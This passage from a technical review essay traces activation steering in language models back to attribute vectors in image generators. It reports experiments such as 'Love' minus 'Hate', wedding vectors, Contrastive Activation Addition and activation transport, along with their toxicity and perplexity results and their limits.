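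For "Love" minus "Hate", the list has two useful entries. GPT-2 splits "Hate" into "H" and "ate", so "Love" needs one space as padding. Every text also begins with a special marker, but activations there don't depend on the text that follows, so they are the same for both prompts and cancel. With the prompt "I hate you because", the edit changes the residual stream at "I" and "hate". Later words get information from those positions through attention, so the program doesn't have to edit every new word. The team applied this vector before layer 6 with a strength of 5.

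Subtracting a second prompt seems to be important. When the researchers used "Love" alone, at a different layer and strength, the reply was still hostile. Much of what the model computes for "Love" would be there for almost any word, so subtracting "Hate" should cancel much of this shared part. But one failed example at different settings is weak evidence for that explanation.

### Testing the wedding vector

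The printed examples make the method look more reliable than it is. The team chose the "so beautiful" reply from 30 attempts and generally picked the best of three for its other examples. They also tried various prompt pairs until they found ones that worked. They disclose all this, and add that several striking results came within Turner's first hour of using the method.

A more systematic test used a vector for weddings, computed by subtracting the activations for a space from those for "weddings". With the vector added at each layer in turn, GPT-2 generated 200 continuations of "I went up to my friend and said", which were checked for nine words, such as "bride" and "honeymoon". When the vector was added at layer 6, over 90% of the continuations contained at least one of these words, compared with about 2% without it. The vector had some effect even at the first layer, and its effect declined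 after layer 6.

A text that just repeats "wedding" would pass a word-counting test, so the researchers also measured how well the steered model predicted text that people had written. They took sentences from 300,000 web documents, half of them about weddings, and divided the steered model's perplexity by that of the ordinary model. For comparison, they put the word "weddings" in front of each sentence without editing any activations.

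| Sentences | Wedding vector | The word "weddings" in front |
|---|---|---|
| About weddings | 0.875 | 0.890 |
| About other things | 0.994 | 1.132 |

A ratio below 1 means better predictions. The vector and the extra word helped about equally with wedding sentences, but the extra word made the model clearly worse at predicting the other sentences. This is better evidence than the word counts. It shows that the edit makes weddings more likely without much harm to unrelated text, and that its effect differs from adding a word to the prompt. The wedding vector also had a negligible effect on how often the model answered general-knowledge questions correctly.

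Weddings may be an unusually easy topic, though. The team made vectors from single words for a range of other topics and had GPT-3.5 judge the resulting texts. Steering made the texts relevant to the chosen topic 5% to 20% more often, except for "art", where it had no such effect.

### Toxicity and the claim to be state of the art

The researchers next used the "Love" minus "Hate" vector to try to make models less toxic. They gave the 6.7-billion-parameter language model OPT 1,000 prompts from a collection that tends to provoke toxic text, and an automatic system scored each continuation. Average toxicity fell 16%, from 0.134 to 0.112, but disfluency, measured by another model's perplexity, rose from 8.9 to 13.8. Both changes were smaller with the newer LLaMA-3, where toxicity fell from 0.114 to 0.108 and disfluency rose from 6.3 to 6.7.

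Turner and colleagues claimed that this was state of the art, because the best competing method for OPT, PREADD, had scored 0.122. PREADD changes the model's output probabilities by comparing its predictions with and without an added prefix. The comparison was not quite fair, since some of the competing methods' results came from other papers that used different settings for choosing each word.

The Activation Addition paper makes the same claim for turning negative film reviews positive, but here the claim depends on comparing results from different models. Activation Addition succeeded 66.9% of the time with LLaMA-3, while PREADD succeeded 62.4% of the time with OPT. With OPT, Activation Addition succeeded only 56.4% of the time, though its text was much more fluent than PREADD's.

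A later version of the paper withdraws the claim and describes the control as "substantial (but not SOTA)", meaning not state of the art. The researchers explain that stronger methods had appeared and that more standardised tests did not show a consistent advantage. These are the later results, with LLaMA models throughout:

| Measure | No steering | Activation Addition | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
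| Toxicity, prompts from the same collection | 0.127 | 0.101 | 0.090 |
| Toxicity, posts from an abusive message board | 0.323 | 0.305 | 0.205 |
| Positive reviews continued negatively | 0.207 | 0.395 | 0.471 |
| Negative reviews continued positively | 0.200 | 0.349 | 0.459 |

The best rival combines the predictions of several models and a classifier, so it needs more components. But in the later version, even PREADD did slightly better than Activation Addition on the first test, with a toxicity of 0.099 and more fluent text. On the message-board posts, steering reduced toxicity by 6% but more than doubled disfluency, from 19.3 to 48.0. The later version is more reliable because it includes more rival methods and the researchers had no incentive to make their own method look worse.

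Activation Addition still has the advantage of requiring only one pair of prompts and no training. Anyone who can run the model with access to its activations can try a new vector within minutes.

### The return to averaging

A vector computed from a single pair of prompts, like one computed from a single pair of faces, includes unintended differences within the pair. "Love" and "Hate" differ in sentiment, but also in spelling, number of tokens and the phrases they usually appear in. Language-model researchers soon began averaging over multiple prompts, as Radford and Larsen had done with faces.

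In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tried to make models answer more truthfully by steering attention heads. Each transformer layer has several of these heads, which work in parallel and bring in different information from earlier positions. The researchers trained a linear probe on every head to tell true answers from false ones, then steered only the heads with the most accurate probes. They tried steering along the probe's weights and along the mean activation for true answers minus the mean for false ones, and the difference of means worked better. This fits the earlier smile vector example, in which the best direction for detecting smiles was not the one that separated the averages. On questions that invite common misconceptions, the method raised the truthfulness of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%.

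Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, including Turner, combined averaging with contrast pairs in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023). Each pair consists of the same multiple-choice question with two answers filled in, for example one that flatters the user and one that does not. The method takes the difference between the pair's activations at the answer letter and averages it over hundreds of questions. The letters have to vary, because if the flattering answer were always A, the average would also contain the difference between the letters A and B. The method then adds the vector at every position after the user's prompt. For seven behaviours, including flattery and refusal, adding the vector generally made the model more likely to choose the matching answer and subtracting it made that answer less likely, whereas the maze vectors had worked in only one direction.

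Sometimes a researcher has examples of the desired text but no natural opposite. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, take the mean activation for the desired texts and subtract the mean for a broad sample of ordinary text. Suppose the mean is (10, 3) for fantasy stories and (10, 1) for text in general. Steering with (10, 3) would mostly add the 10 that all text shares, while the difference, (0, 2), contains only what distinguishes fantasy. The researchers used such vectors to steer story continuations towards a chosen genre.

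*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) presents a wider set of methods. One collects activations under contrasting instructions, such as to be honest or dishonest, and uses PCA to find the main direction among the differences. Adding a direction for honesty improved Llama 2's score on the same kind of misconception questions. Another version scored higher but needs more compute, because it computes a new difference for every input, as DFI did for every photograph.

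The vectors for smiles, cheese, love and multiple-choice behaviours all come from subtraction, but they differ in almost everything else:

| Vector | Inputs subtracted | Examples | Where added | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | Smiling faces minus unsmiling faces | Up to about 200,000 photographs | Latent code, before the generator runs | The generated face |
| Cheese | A maze with cheese minus the same maze without it | One pair | Feature maps halfway through the network, at every move | The mouse's path |
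| Love | "Love" minus "Hate" | One pair | Residual stream before layer 6, at two positions of the prompt | The sentiment of the text |
| Contrastive Activation Addition | A question with one answer minus the same question with the other | Hundreds of pairs | Residual stream at one layer, at every position after the prompt | Chosen answers and written replies |

White's blur vector is a closer image precedent for Contrastive Activation Addition than his smile vector or any other image work. The blur vector and Contrastive Activation Addition both average the differences within many pairs of examples that are alike except for one property. Such pairs are easier to make with text because a researcher can change only the answer to a question.

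### How much came from image models

Turner and colleagues knew about the image work when they published their GPT-2 results, though their citations don't show that it gave them the idea. Their paper cites the smile vectors of Larsen and White as a long-established way of steering images. Their first online announcement, in May 2023, had a longer review of earlier work that also covered DFI and Goh's atoms.

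The maze project is the more direct source, and the evidence for this is strong. The same people used the same procedure in both projects, and Turner's post on the top-right vector ends by announcing tests on language models. The GPT-2 paper also cites the maze results as one reason to expect the middle layers to work best. In this sense the method came from a vision network, though that network chooses moves in a maze rather than generating images.

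It is much less clear that the maze project owed anything to smile vectors. Mini and colleagues cite no work on the latent spaces of image generators, and the team preferred quick experiments to literature reviews. They take the term "steering vectors" from Subramani and colleagues and "contrast pair" from Burns and colleagues, who had looked for a direction in language models that separates true from false statements. Turner got the idea for the cheese vector from work on a "truth vector", which was probably the same research. If so, the idea went from language models to a vision network and back.

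Turner's questions at the time fit this account. He wondered why the vectors did not break the network's calculations, and whether it mattered that they moved activations away from their usual values. White had considered the second question for image generators in 2016. In his post, Turner mentions related work that made him more optimistic about language models. He does not identify that work, so the smile vectors may have encouraged him at that stage.

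The vector arithmetic could have come directly from work on word vectors rather than from image models. The GPT-2 paper cites Mikolov's work, which is also where Larsen and colleagues got their idea. In that case, image editing and text steering would both derive from the same work on words.

Activation Addition does more than add and subtract word vectors. Turner and colleagues tested this by taking the vectors for "Anger" and "Calm" that the model looks up before its first layer and adding their difference at layer 20. This had little effect, whereas adding the difference between the layer 20 activations made the text angry. Activations from layer 2 had an effect in between. The researchers conclude that most of the effect comes from the processing between the lookup and layer 20. Vector length may explain part of the contrast, because vectors in early layers are much shorter than those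 in later ones and the researchers did not scale them to match.

An influence from image generators is much better documented for gradient search, which led from PPGN to PPLM and then to Subramani's vectors. This line of work passed on the idea of changing a frozen language model's activations, but not the method of subtracting averages, which PPGN and PPLM do not use.

Inference-Time Intervention suggests that researchers arrived at steering language models through their activations by more than one route. Turner and colleagues say that Li's group developed its similar method independently. That group had its own links to image research. Martin Wattenberg co-wrote both TCAV and Inference-Time Intervention, and Kenneth Li had earlier worked with David Bau, who led *GAN Dissection*, on a transformer that plays the board game Othello. These links are only circumstantial evidence, but they make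 it plausible that experience with image networks helped Li's group too.

Two groups arrived at nearly the same method within months, so probably no single precedent was essential. By 2023, anyone who had read about word vectors and could record a model's activations had most of what they needed to try it. Smile vectors are an earlier case of the same method and may have encouraged the GPT-2 team, but there is no documented evidence that language-model steering was derived from them.

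## Which properties of image-model directions hold in language models

Steering vectors and attribute vectors follow the same formula, h′ = h + αv. Steering vectors should share any faults of attribute vectors that come from the arithmetic or the choice of examples. Faults that come from the way image generators work may not occur in language models, which may have others instead.

### Side effects on other behaviour

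Adding glasses to a generated face also made it look older. Shen and colleagues could measure this because one network scored every face for five attributes. Steered text can change in many more ways, and the usual tests cover only general ability. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, steered two language models away from toxic text. Besides toxicity, they measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, and perplexity on 20,000 sentences from Wikipedia:

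| Model | Toxic continuations | MMLU accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 4.17% → 0.56% | 53.1% → 51.3% | 13.98 → 14.79 |
| Llama3-8B | 5.80% → 1.35% | 65.3% → 64.5% | 9.06 → 9.56 |

These side effects are small compared with the large reduction in toxicity. But a loss of a point or two on a knowledge test doesn't show whether the model also started to flatter people more or refuse more requests. A test like the one for faces would apply one vector and then score the text for many behaviours.

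Turner and colleagues found a clear case of entanglement in GPT-2-XL. They subtracted the activations for a space from those for "worst" and tested the resulting vector on reviews of a Las Vegas buffet restaurant. When they added it anywhere after the first few layers, the model predicted negative reviews better, as intended. It also predicted neutral and positive reviews better, though by less. By contrast, a wedding vector added at layers 10 to 17 left sentences about the shipping industry almost unchanged. The "worst" vector probably contains much of what goes with the word, including that someone is reviewing something. Subtracting "best" instead of a space should cancel most of that, much as White cancelled gender by using balanced photographs.

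### Choosing which activations to subtract

A photograph has one latent code, but a text has activations at every token, so a researcher has to choose where to read them. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, tested how much this choice matters. They steered three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters toward 20 targets: mentioning one of 11 concepts, writing in one of seven styles, refusing, and giving nonsensical but readable answers. They varied the text used to compute each vector and the tokens at which they read the activations, but kept the steering method the same.

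For a vector that adds emoji, the text could be an instruction to use emoji followed by a question, the same text with an emoji-filled reply, or the reply alone. An automatic judge counted a steered answer as a success only if it showed the target behaviour and was still readable. These are the success rates, averaged over the three models:

| Text used to compute the vector | Last token | Average over all tokens |
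|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Instruction, question and reply | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Reply alone | 0.216 | 0.198 |

The replies that were full of emoji gave the worst vectors. (Each figure is for the best layers and strength the researchers could find, so they would be lower in ordinary use. A check on held-out questions still favoured the instruction and question over the reply alone.)

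Ye and colleagues conclude that the useful activations come from just before the model produces the behaviour, and that later activations mostly reflect what the text already contains. They tested this on 16 tasks, such as naming the opposite of a word, where the model finishes the task as soon as it gives the answer. Vectors read just before the answer steered far better than averages over text that included it. Halfway through an emoji-filled reply, the activations reflect the emoji already written but also come just before more emoji, which would explain why averaging over whole replies sometimes works.

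Image classifiers recognize content, and image generators produce it. A language model uses the same residual stream for both, so it is easy to compute a steering vector from the wrong kind of activation.

To check their explanation, the researchers took vectors computed from text with replies and removed the part that lay along a direction taken from just before the behaviour. They used the projection formula that Shen and colleagues had used to remove gender from an age edit. For vectors from the instruction, question and reply, success fell from 0.521 to 0.305 in Gemma, from 0.231 to 0.149 in Llama and from 0.527 to 0.334 in Qwen. Projection can therefore remove an effect in a language model too, but here it removed the wanted effect, and the experiment did not measure whether it can remove an unwanted one. In StyleGAN, ageing a face still added glasses even though the age and glasses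 directions were already at right angles.

The evidence for carefully matched pairs is better. Suppose the full text tells the model to mention dogs, gives some examples, asks a new question and ends with "During the week, I feel less stressed with my". The activations at that last word contain the preparation for "dog", but also everything that goes with the question and the unfinished sentence. Ye and colleagues therefore ran the question and the unfinished sentence again without the instruction or examples, and subtracted those activations. They call this tail subtraction. These are the success rates for averaged vectors:

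| Model | Nothing subtracted | Negative examples subtracted | Tail subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.288 | 0.601 | 0.863 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.168 | 0.348 | 0.546 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.406 | 0.584 | 0.725 |

White's blurred copies of photographs worked on the same principle. Some of the improvement may come from fewer side effects rather than a stronger effect on the target, because unreadable answers count as failures. The scores do not separate the two, and they do not measure other behaviours.

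### When a step is too large

White's generator works best with codes whose length is close to 10, so length alone can show when an edit has gone too far. Length matters less in GPT-2-XL, because the model rescales a copy of the residual stream to a standard length before every attention or MLP step. The input to each step therefore depends mainly on the direction of h + αv.

The vector for "Anger" minus "Calm" is about as long as the residual stream vector it is added to. If the two are also roughly perpendicular, adding the "Anger" minus "Calm" vector at strength 1 turns the residual stream by 45°, strength 10 by 84°, and strength 2,000 by 89.97°. During training, later layers receive only activations that earlier layers compute from text. At high strengths, the added vector is so much larger than those activations that the sum points in almost the same direction whatever the word at that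 position.

This arithmetic also suggests why Turner and colleagues could use a strength of 2,000 without breaking the model, since most of the damage that rescaling allows has already happened at 10. Given a prompt about a dead dog and a refused pay rise, GPT-2-XL went on coherently about the stress of being denied a job. (It did not sound especially angry.)

At the same layer, another vector, "I talk about weddings constantly" minus "I do not talk about weddings constantly", made the output incoherent at a strength of only 100. The model wrote fragments such as "I don't know what i n the being of it". Turner and colleagues say they do not know why the larger strength worked and the smaller one failed.

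One possible explanation is the number of words each vector changed. The anger vector covers two tokens, and the prompt about the dog has about 18, so the model could still get most of the prompt from the other positions. The longer wedding phrase has seven words and its prompt has eight, so that vector overwrote nearly everything. Another of their experiments fits this explanation. A short wedding vector left the text coherent when they added it at the start or middle of the prompt, but not at the end, where the model has to choose the next word.

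Much smaller strengths can also do harm. A "weddings" vector applied before layer 16 made the model worse at predicting ordinary sentences at any strength above 3.

The direction of a step matters as well as its size. Turner and colleagues added a random vector as long as the anger vector and saw no clear change in the text. A random vector ten times that length did change the text, making Shrek female, but left it about as coherent as before. Kwon and colleagues' diffusion model also tolerated random shifts, but the maze network did not.

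### Setting the strength for each input

A fixed strength pushes every activation equally far, including those that already have the desired property. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates a new strength for each layer and token. It takes v as the difference between the mean activations on prompts where the model shows the desired behaviour and on prompts where it does not. It then reduces the activations to a few principal components and chooses a boundary that contains 95% of the group with the behaviour. It measures distance in standard deviations, so the boundary extends further in directions where the group varies more. The strength is the largest α that keeps the steered activation, h + αv, inside the boundary.

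For example, suppose the group is centred on (3, 0) with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, the boundary is 2 standard deviations from the centre, and v is (1, 0). An activation at (0, 0) gets α = 5, which moves it to the far edge of the group. One at (4, 0) gets α = 1, and one at (6, 0) gets α = −1 because it is already past that edge. An activation at (0, 3) can't reach the group at any strength, so the method uses α = 3, which brings it closest.

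The researchers compared this with two fixed strengths of Contrastive Activation Addition and with MERA, a method that sets the strength from the output of a linear probe. They used six models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. The score is the share of undesired answers that steering corrected or, if steering made things worse overall, minus the share of desired answers that it spoiled. These are averages over the six models for three tests with free-form answers:

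| Method | Score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| In-Distribution Steering | 0.55 | 4.75 |
| Fixed strength of 1 | 0.32 | 4.29 |
| Fixed strength of 1.5 | 0.27 | 4.57 |
| MERA | 0.18 | 7.66 |

No fixed strength suited every case. In the test with harmful requests, raising it from 1 to 1.5 cut the score of Llama-3.2-1B from 0.73 to 0.05. In a test about short-sighted rewards, the same increase raised the score of Gemma-2-2B from 0.02 to 0.22.

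However, the fixed method may have done badly partly because it steered less in total. In Gemma-2-2B, the fixed strength of 1 averaged only 0.08 over all layers and tokens, while In-Distribution Steering averaged between 0.12 and 0.33. This gap in average strength was smallest in the test with harmful requests, where the fixed strength of 1 scored nearly as well over the six models (0.84 against 0.86) and produced more fluent text.

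Vogels and colleagues attribute MERA's worst results to excessive strength. In the test with harmful requests, MERA's strength averaged 0.28 in Gemma-2-2B, more than twice that of their own method, and the model repeated fragments of words. But their method averaged 0.33 in the test about rewards without causing such repetition. The safe range depends on the direction, as it did in GAN faces, where head rotation failed at much lower strengths than face roundness.

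### Behaviours that resist steering

Choosing the right strength does not help if v is a poor direction for the behaviour. In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) looks for ways to recognise such vectors. Braun applies Contrastive Activation Addition to Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Earlier tests had found that steering worked well on only some of these sets, and that even a vector with a good average effect could have no effect, or the opposite of the intended one, on particular questions.

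Two measurements of the training activations predicted how reliable a vector would be. One is whether the contrast pairs' differences point in a similar direction. If two pairs have the differences (2, 1) and (2, −1), their average is (2, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with it. If the differences are (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0) and the cosine similarity is 0.32, so the average describes neither pair well. Fournier and colleagues had asked much the same question about pairs of words.

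The other measurement is how well v separates activations with the behaviour from those without it. White had proposed judging smile vectors in much the same way. Braun's results give that proposal some support, although they come from a language model and concern differences between whole behaviours. Both measurements need only the training activations, so a researcher can make them before steering.

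Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single straight direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. That is plausible, but low agreement could also come from bad examples. A language model wrote the questions, and in some sets the two answers may not differ consistently in the intended way. CelebA's oval-face labels caused a similar problem.

The thesis also compares seven types of training prompt. For the same behaviour, they produced vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. So a vector can work without being the only direction for a behaviour, or the one the model uses.

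In tests by Vogels and colleagues, steering sometimes backfired. They ran seven multiple-choice tests on six models, for a total of 42 combinations. Steering at a fixed strength of 1 reduced the share of desired answers in six combinations, and In-Distribution Steering reduced it in seven, five of which involved Qwen models. In the worst case, steering meant to make Qwen-2.5-7B more accurate on MMLU cut its number of correct answers by 49%. These figures are totals for whole tests, so steering may have spoiled individual answers in the other combinations too.

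The choice of examples may have contributed to the MMLU result. Vogels and colleagues sorted prompts by whether the model already behaved as desired, instead of using contrast pairs. For MMLU, they therefore compared questions the model got right with questions it got wrong, which probably also differ in subject and difficulty. If the resulting direction represents easy questions, adding it would not give the model the knowledge it lacks.

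### One method for text and pictures

Rodríguez and colleagues made the most direct comparison by running one method, activation transport, on both image and language models. The method tries to match the spread of the desired activations as well as their mean.

Suppose an activation has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 for toxic text, and a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 for non-toxic text. Ordinary steering adds 3. An activation of 4 then becomes 7, which is four standard deviations above the non-toxic mean. Halving the activation before adding 3 gives 5, which is only two standard deviations above that mean.

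For each activation, the method learns a map

T(a) = ωa + β.

The method sorts the values from the source texts and those from the target texts, pairs them in order from smallest to largest, and fits a straight line through the pairs. The texts do not have to come in pairs. If the source values are 1, 3 and 5 and the target values are 4, 5 and 6, the line has slope ω = 0.5 and intercept β = 3.5. The formula for ω printed in the paper would give 2 here, apparently by mistake, because it divides by the spread of the target values instead of the spread of the source values.

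With ω fixed at 1, this is ordinary steering. With ω = 0, it sets the activation to a constant, as Bau and colleagues did when they ablated tree units or inserted door units. Users control the strength through

a′ = (1 − λ)a + λT(a),

where λ = 0 changes nothing and λ = 1 applies the whole map.

The researchers ran the method on the language models Gemma2-2B and Llama3-8B and on two text-to-image diffusion models, SDXL and FLUX.1-schnell. In SDXL they edited a U-Net and in FLUX a transformer. They made the source and target sets for the images from captions, for example by adding words for a watercolour or cyberpunk style to 2,048 ordinary captions. CLIP then judged whether the pictures for 512 other captions had the style. The table gives results for transport, along with the strength that worked best for it and for a version of Inference-Time Intervention:

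| Model | Measure | Before | Transport | Best λ | Best strength for the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | Toxic continuations | 4.17% | 0.56% | 1 | 8 |
| Llama3-8B | Toxic continuations | 5.80% | 1.35% | 1 | 3 |
| Gemma2-2B | Truthful choices | 21.1% | 26.0% | 1 | 2 |
| Llama3-8B | Truthful choices | 25.5% | 33.2% | 1 | 2 |
| SDXL | Pictures in the chosen style | about 12% | about 95% | 1 | 2 |

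In FLUX, the style was also strongest at λ = 1, and the rival method's was strongest at a strength of 1. At full strength, the SDXL pictures kept about 80% of their similarity to the original caption. The percentages for text and pictures measure different things, so we can't use them to tell which kind of model is easier to steer. But the same setting worked in all the models, which is useful because much of the work in steering is finding the right strength.

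Matching the spread seems to matter less than the theory suggests. When the researchers used the same procedure to shift only the mean, toxicity fell to 0.54% in Gemma2-2B and 1.38% in Llama3-8B, almost exactly the same as with the full method. Truthfulness was less than one percentage point lower. The full method had a clearer advantage when they made Gemma2-2B write about a chosen concept. Its effect was again strongest near λ = 1, while the mean shift needed about 2.5.

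Other methods carried over less well. AURA, which weakens the activations most associated with toxic text, halved toxicity in Gemma2-2B but produced noisy pictures in the image models. Another test was whether steering could stop the image models from drawing things that a caption excluded. Given the caption "a pink elephant is missing", SDXL tends to draw one. Transport gradually removed the elephant and mostly preserved the rest of the picture. Inference-Time Intervention had worked reasonably well for truthfulness and toxicity in text, but it removed excluded objects only at strengths that also destroyed the content of the picture.

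Activation transport fits its maps one layer at a time, recalculating the later activations after each fit. *LinEAS* (2025), from many of the same researchers, trains the maps for all layers together, because a change in one layer alters the input to the next. Training sorts the steered and target activation values and measures the gaps between the two sorted sets. The conference abstract claims that *LinEAS* needs only a handful of unpaired examples. It also claims that the method outperforms similar methods on toxicity in language models and beats existing steering methods at adding and removing concepts in single-step image generators. The transport experiments ran SDXL with four steps, so the two papers' image results are not directly comparable.

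*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) extends *LinEAS* with a steering strength for each input, which a logistic regression sets between 0 and 1. At first the learned strengths were all close to 1, because nothing in the training favoured leaving an activation unchanged. A penalty on changes to the original activations, presumably for texts that already have the desired property, fixed this.

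### Why adding a vector works

One explanation for why edited latent codes still give sensible pictures is that a VAE or GAN is trained to produce one from almost any code in the usual range. Language models are not trained this way, and most of the random vectors that Subramani and colleagues sampled did not make GPT-2 write a full sentence.

A smooth latent space helps with sampling random codes and interpolating between codes, but editing doesn't require one, because DFI worked with a classifier's features.

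For transformers, the usual explanation is that layers communicate by addition. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey, write the output of a layer as

x′ = x + attention(x) + MLP(x + attention(x)).

The input x stays in the sum, so a vector added at layer 6 remains there for every later layer unless one of them cancels it. (The survey leaves out the rescaling step for simplicity, which is reasonable for small edits but not for a strength of 2,000.) In a network without a residual stream, each layer replaces the activations, so the vector affects later layers only through the next layer's output.

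The addition of layer outputs can't fully explain why steering works either. The face generator of Radford and colleagues had no residual stream, yet its "turn" vector worked. An untrained transformer already adds its layers' outputs, but it has not learned any concepts, such as weddings, that a vector could steer toward. *Linear Steerability in Language Models* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025) accordingly treats steerability as a property that emerges and evolves, and notes that the conditions for an effective edit are still unclear.

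Generators, classifiers and transformers all compute weighted sums of their activations. Adding a vector to the activations h immediately changes such a sum by the same amount whatever h is, as in the first step of a generator edited with SeFa. Training can therefore give a property a consistent direction that later weights can detect. The nonlinear steps that follow can still change or suppress the effect, as happened when Bau and colleagues tried to add doors to the sky in generated images.

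An experiment on GPT-2-XL offers some support for the idea that language models spread a property over many numbers, whereas in StyleGAN2 a single channel could control grey hair. Turner and colleagues added only the first part of a wedding vector's 1,600 numbers and counted wedding words in the model's output for six prompts. The count generally rose as they included more numbers, though for five prompts it stayed near zero until they included at least 60%. A property spread over many numbers should behave roughly like this, because each additional number contributes a little to the weighted sums. For the sixth prompt, however, 70% of the vector produced more wedding words than all of it, and the researchers say they are confused about how to interpret the data.

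*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026), a doctoral thesis by one of the researchers behind *LinEAS*, may help explain why such different networks end up with usable directions. It argues that networks trained separately on related data arrange concepts in similar ways. Their raw activations may look unrelated, but the angles between corresponding concepts tend to match, sometimes even between a vision model and a language model. If so, a direction for a property could reflect the structure of the data more than the design of the network. But matching angles alone do not explain why moving along a direction changes the output, and two networks could arrange concepts alike even if that arrangement were strongly curved.
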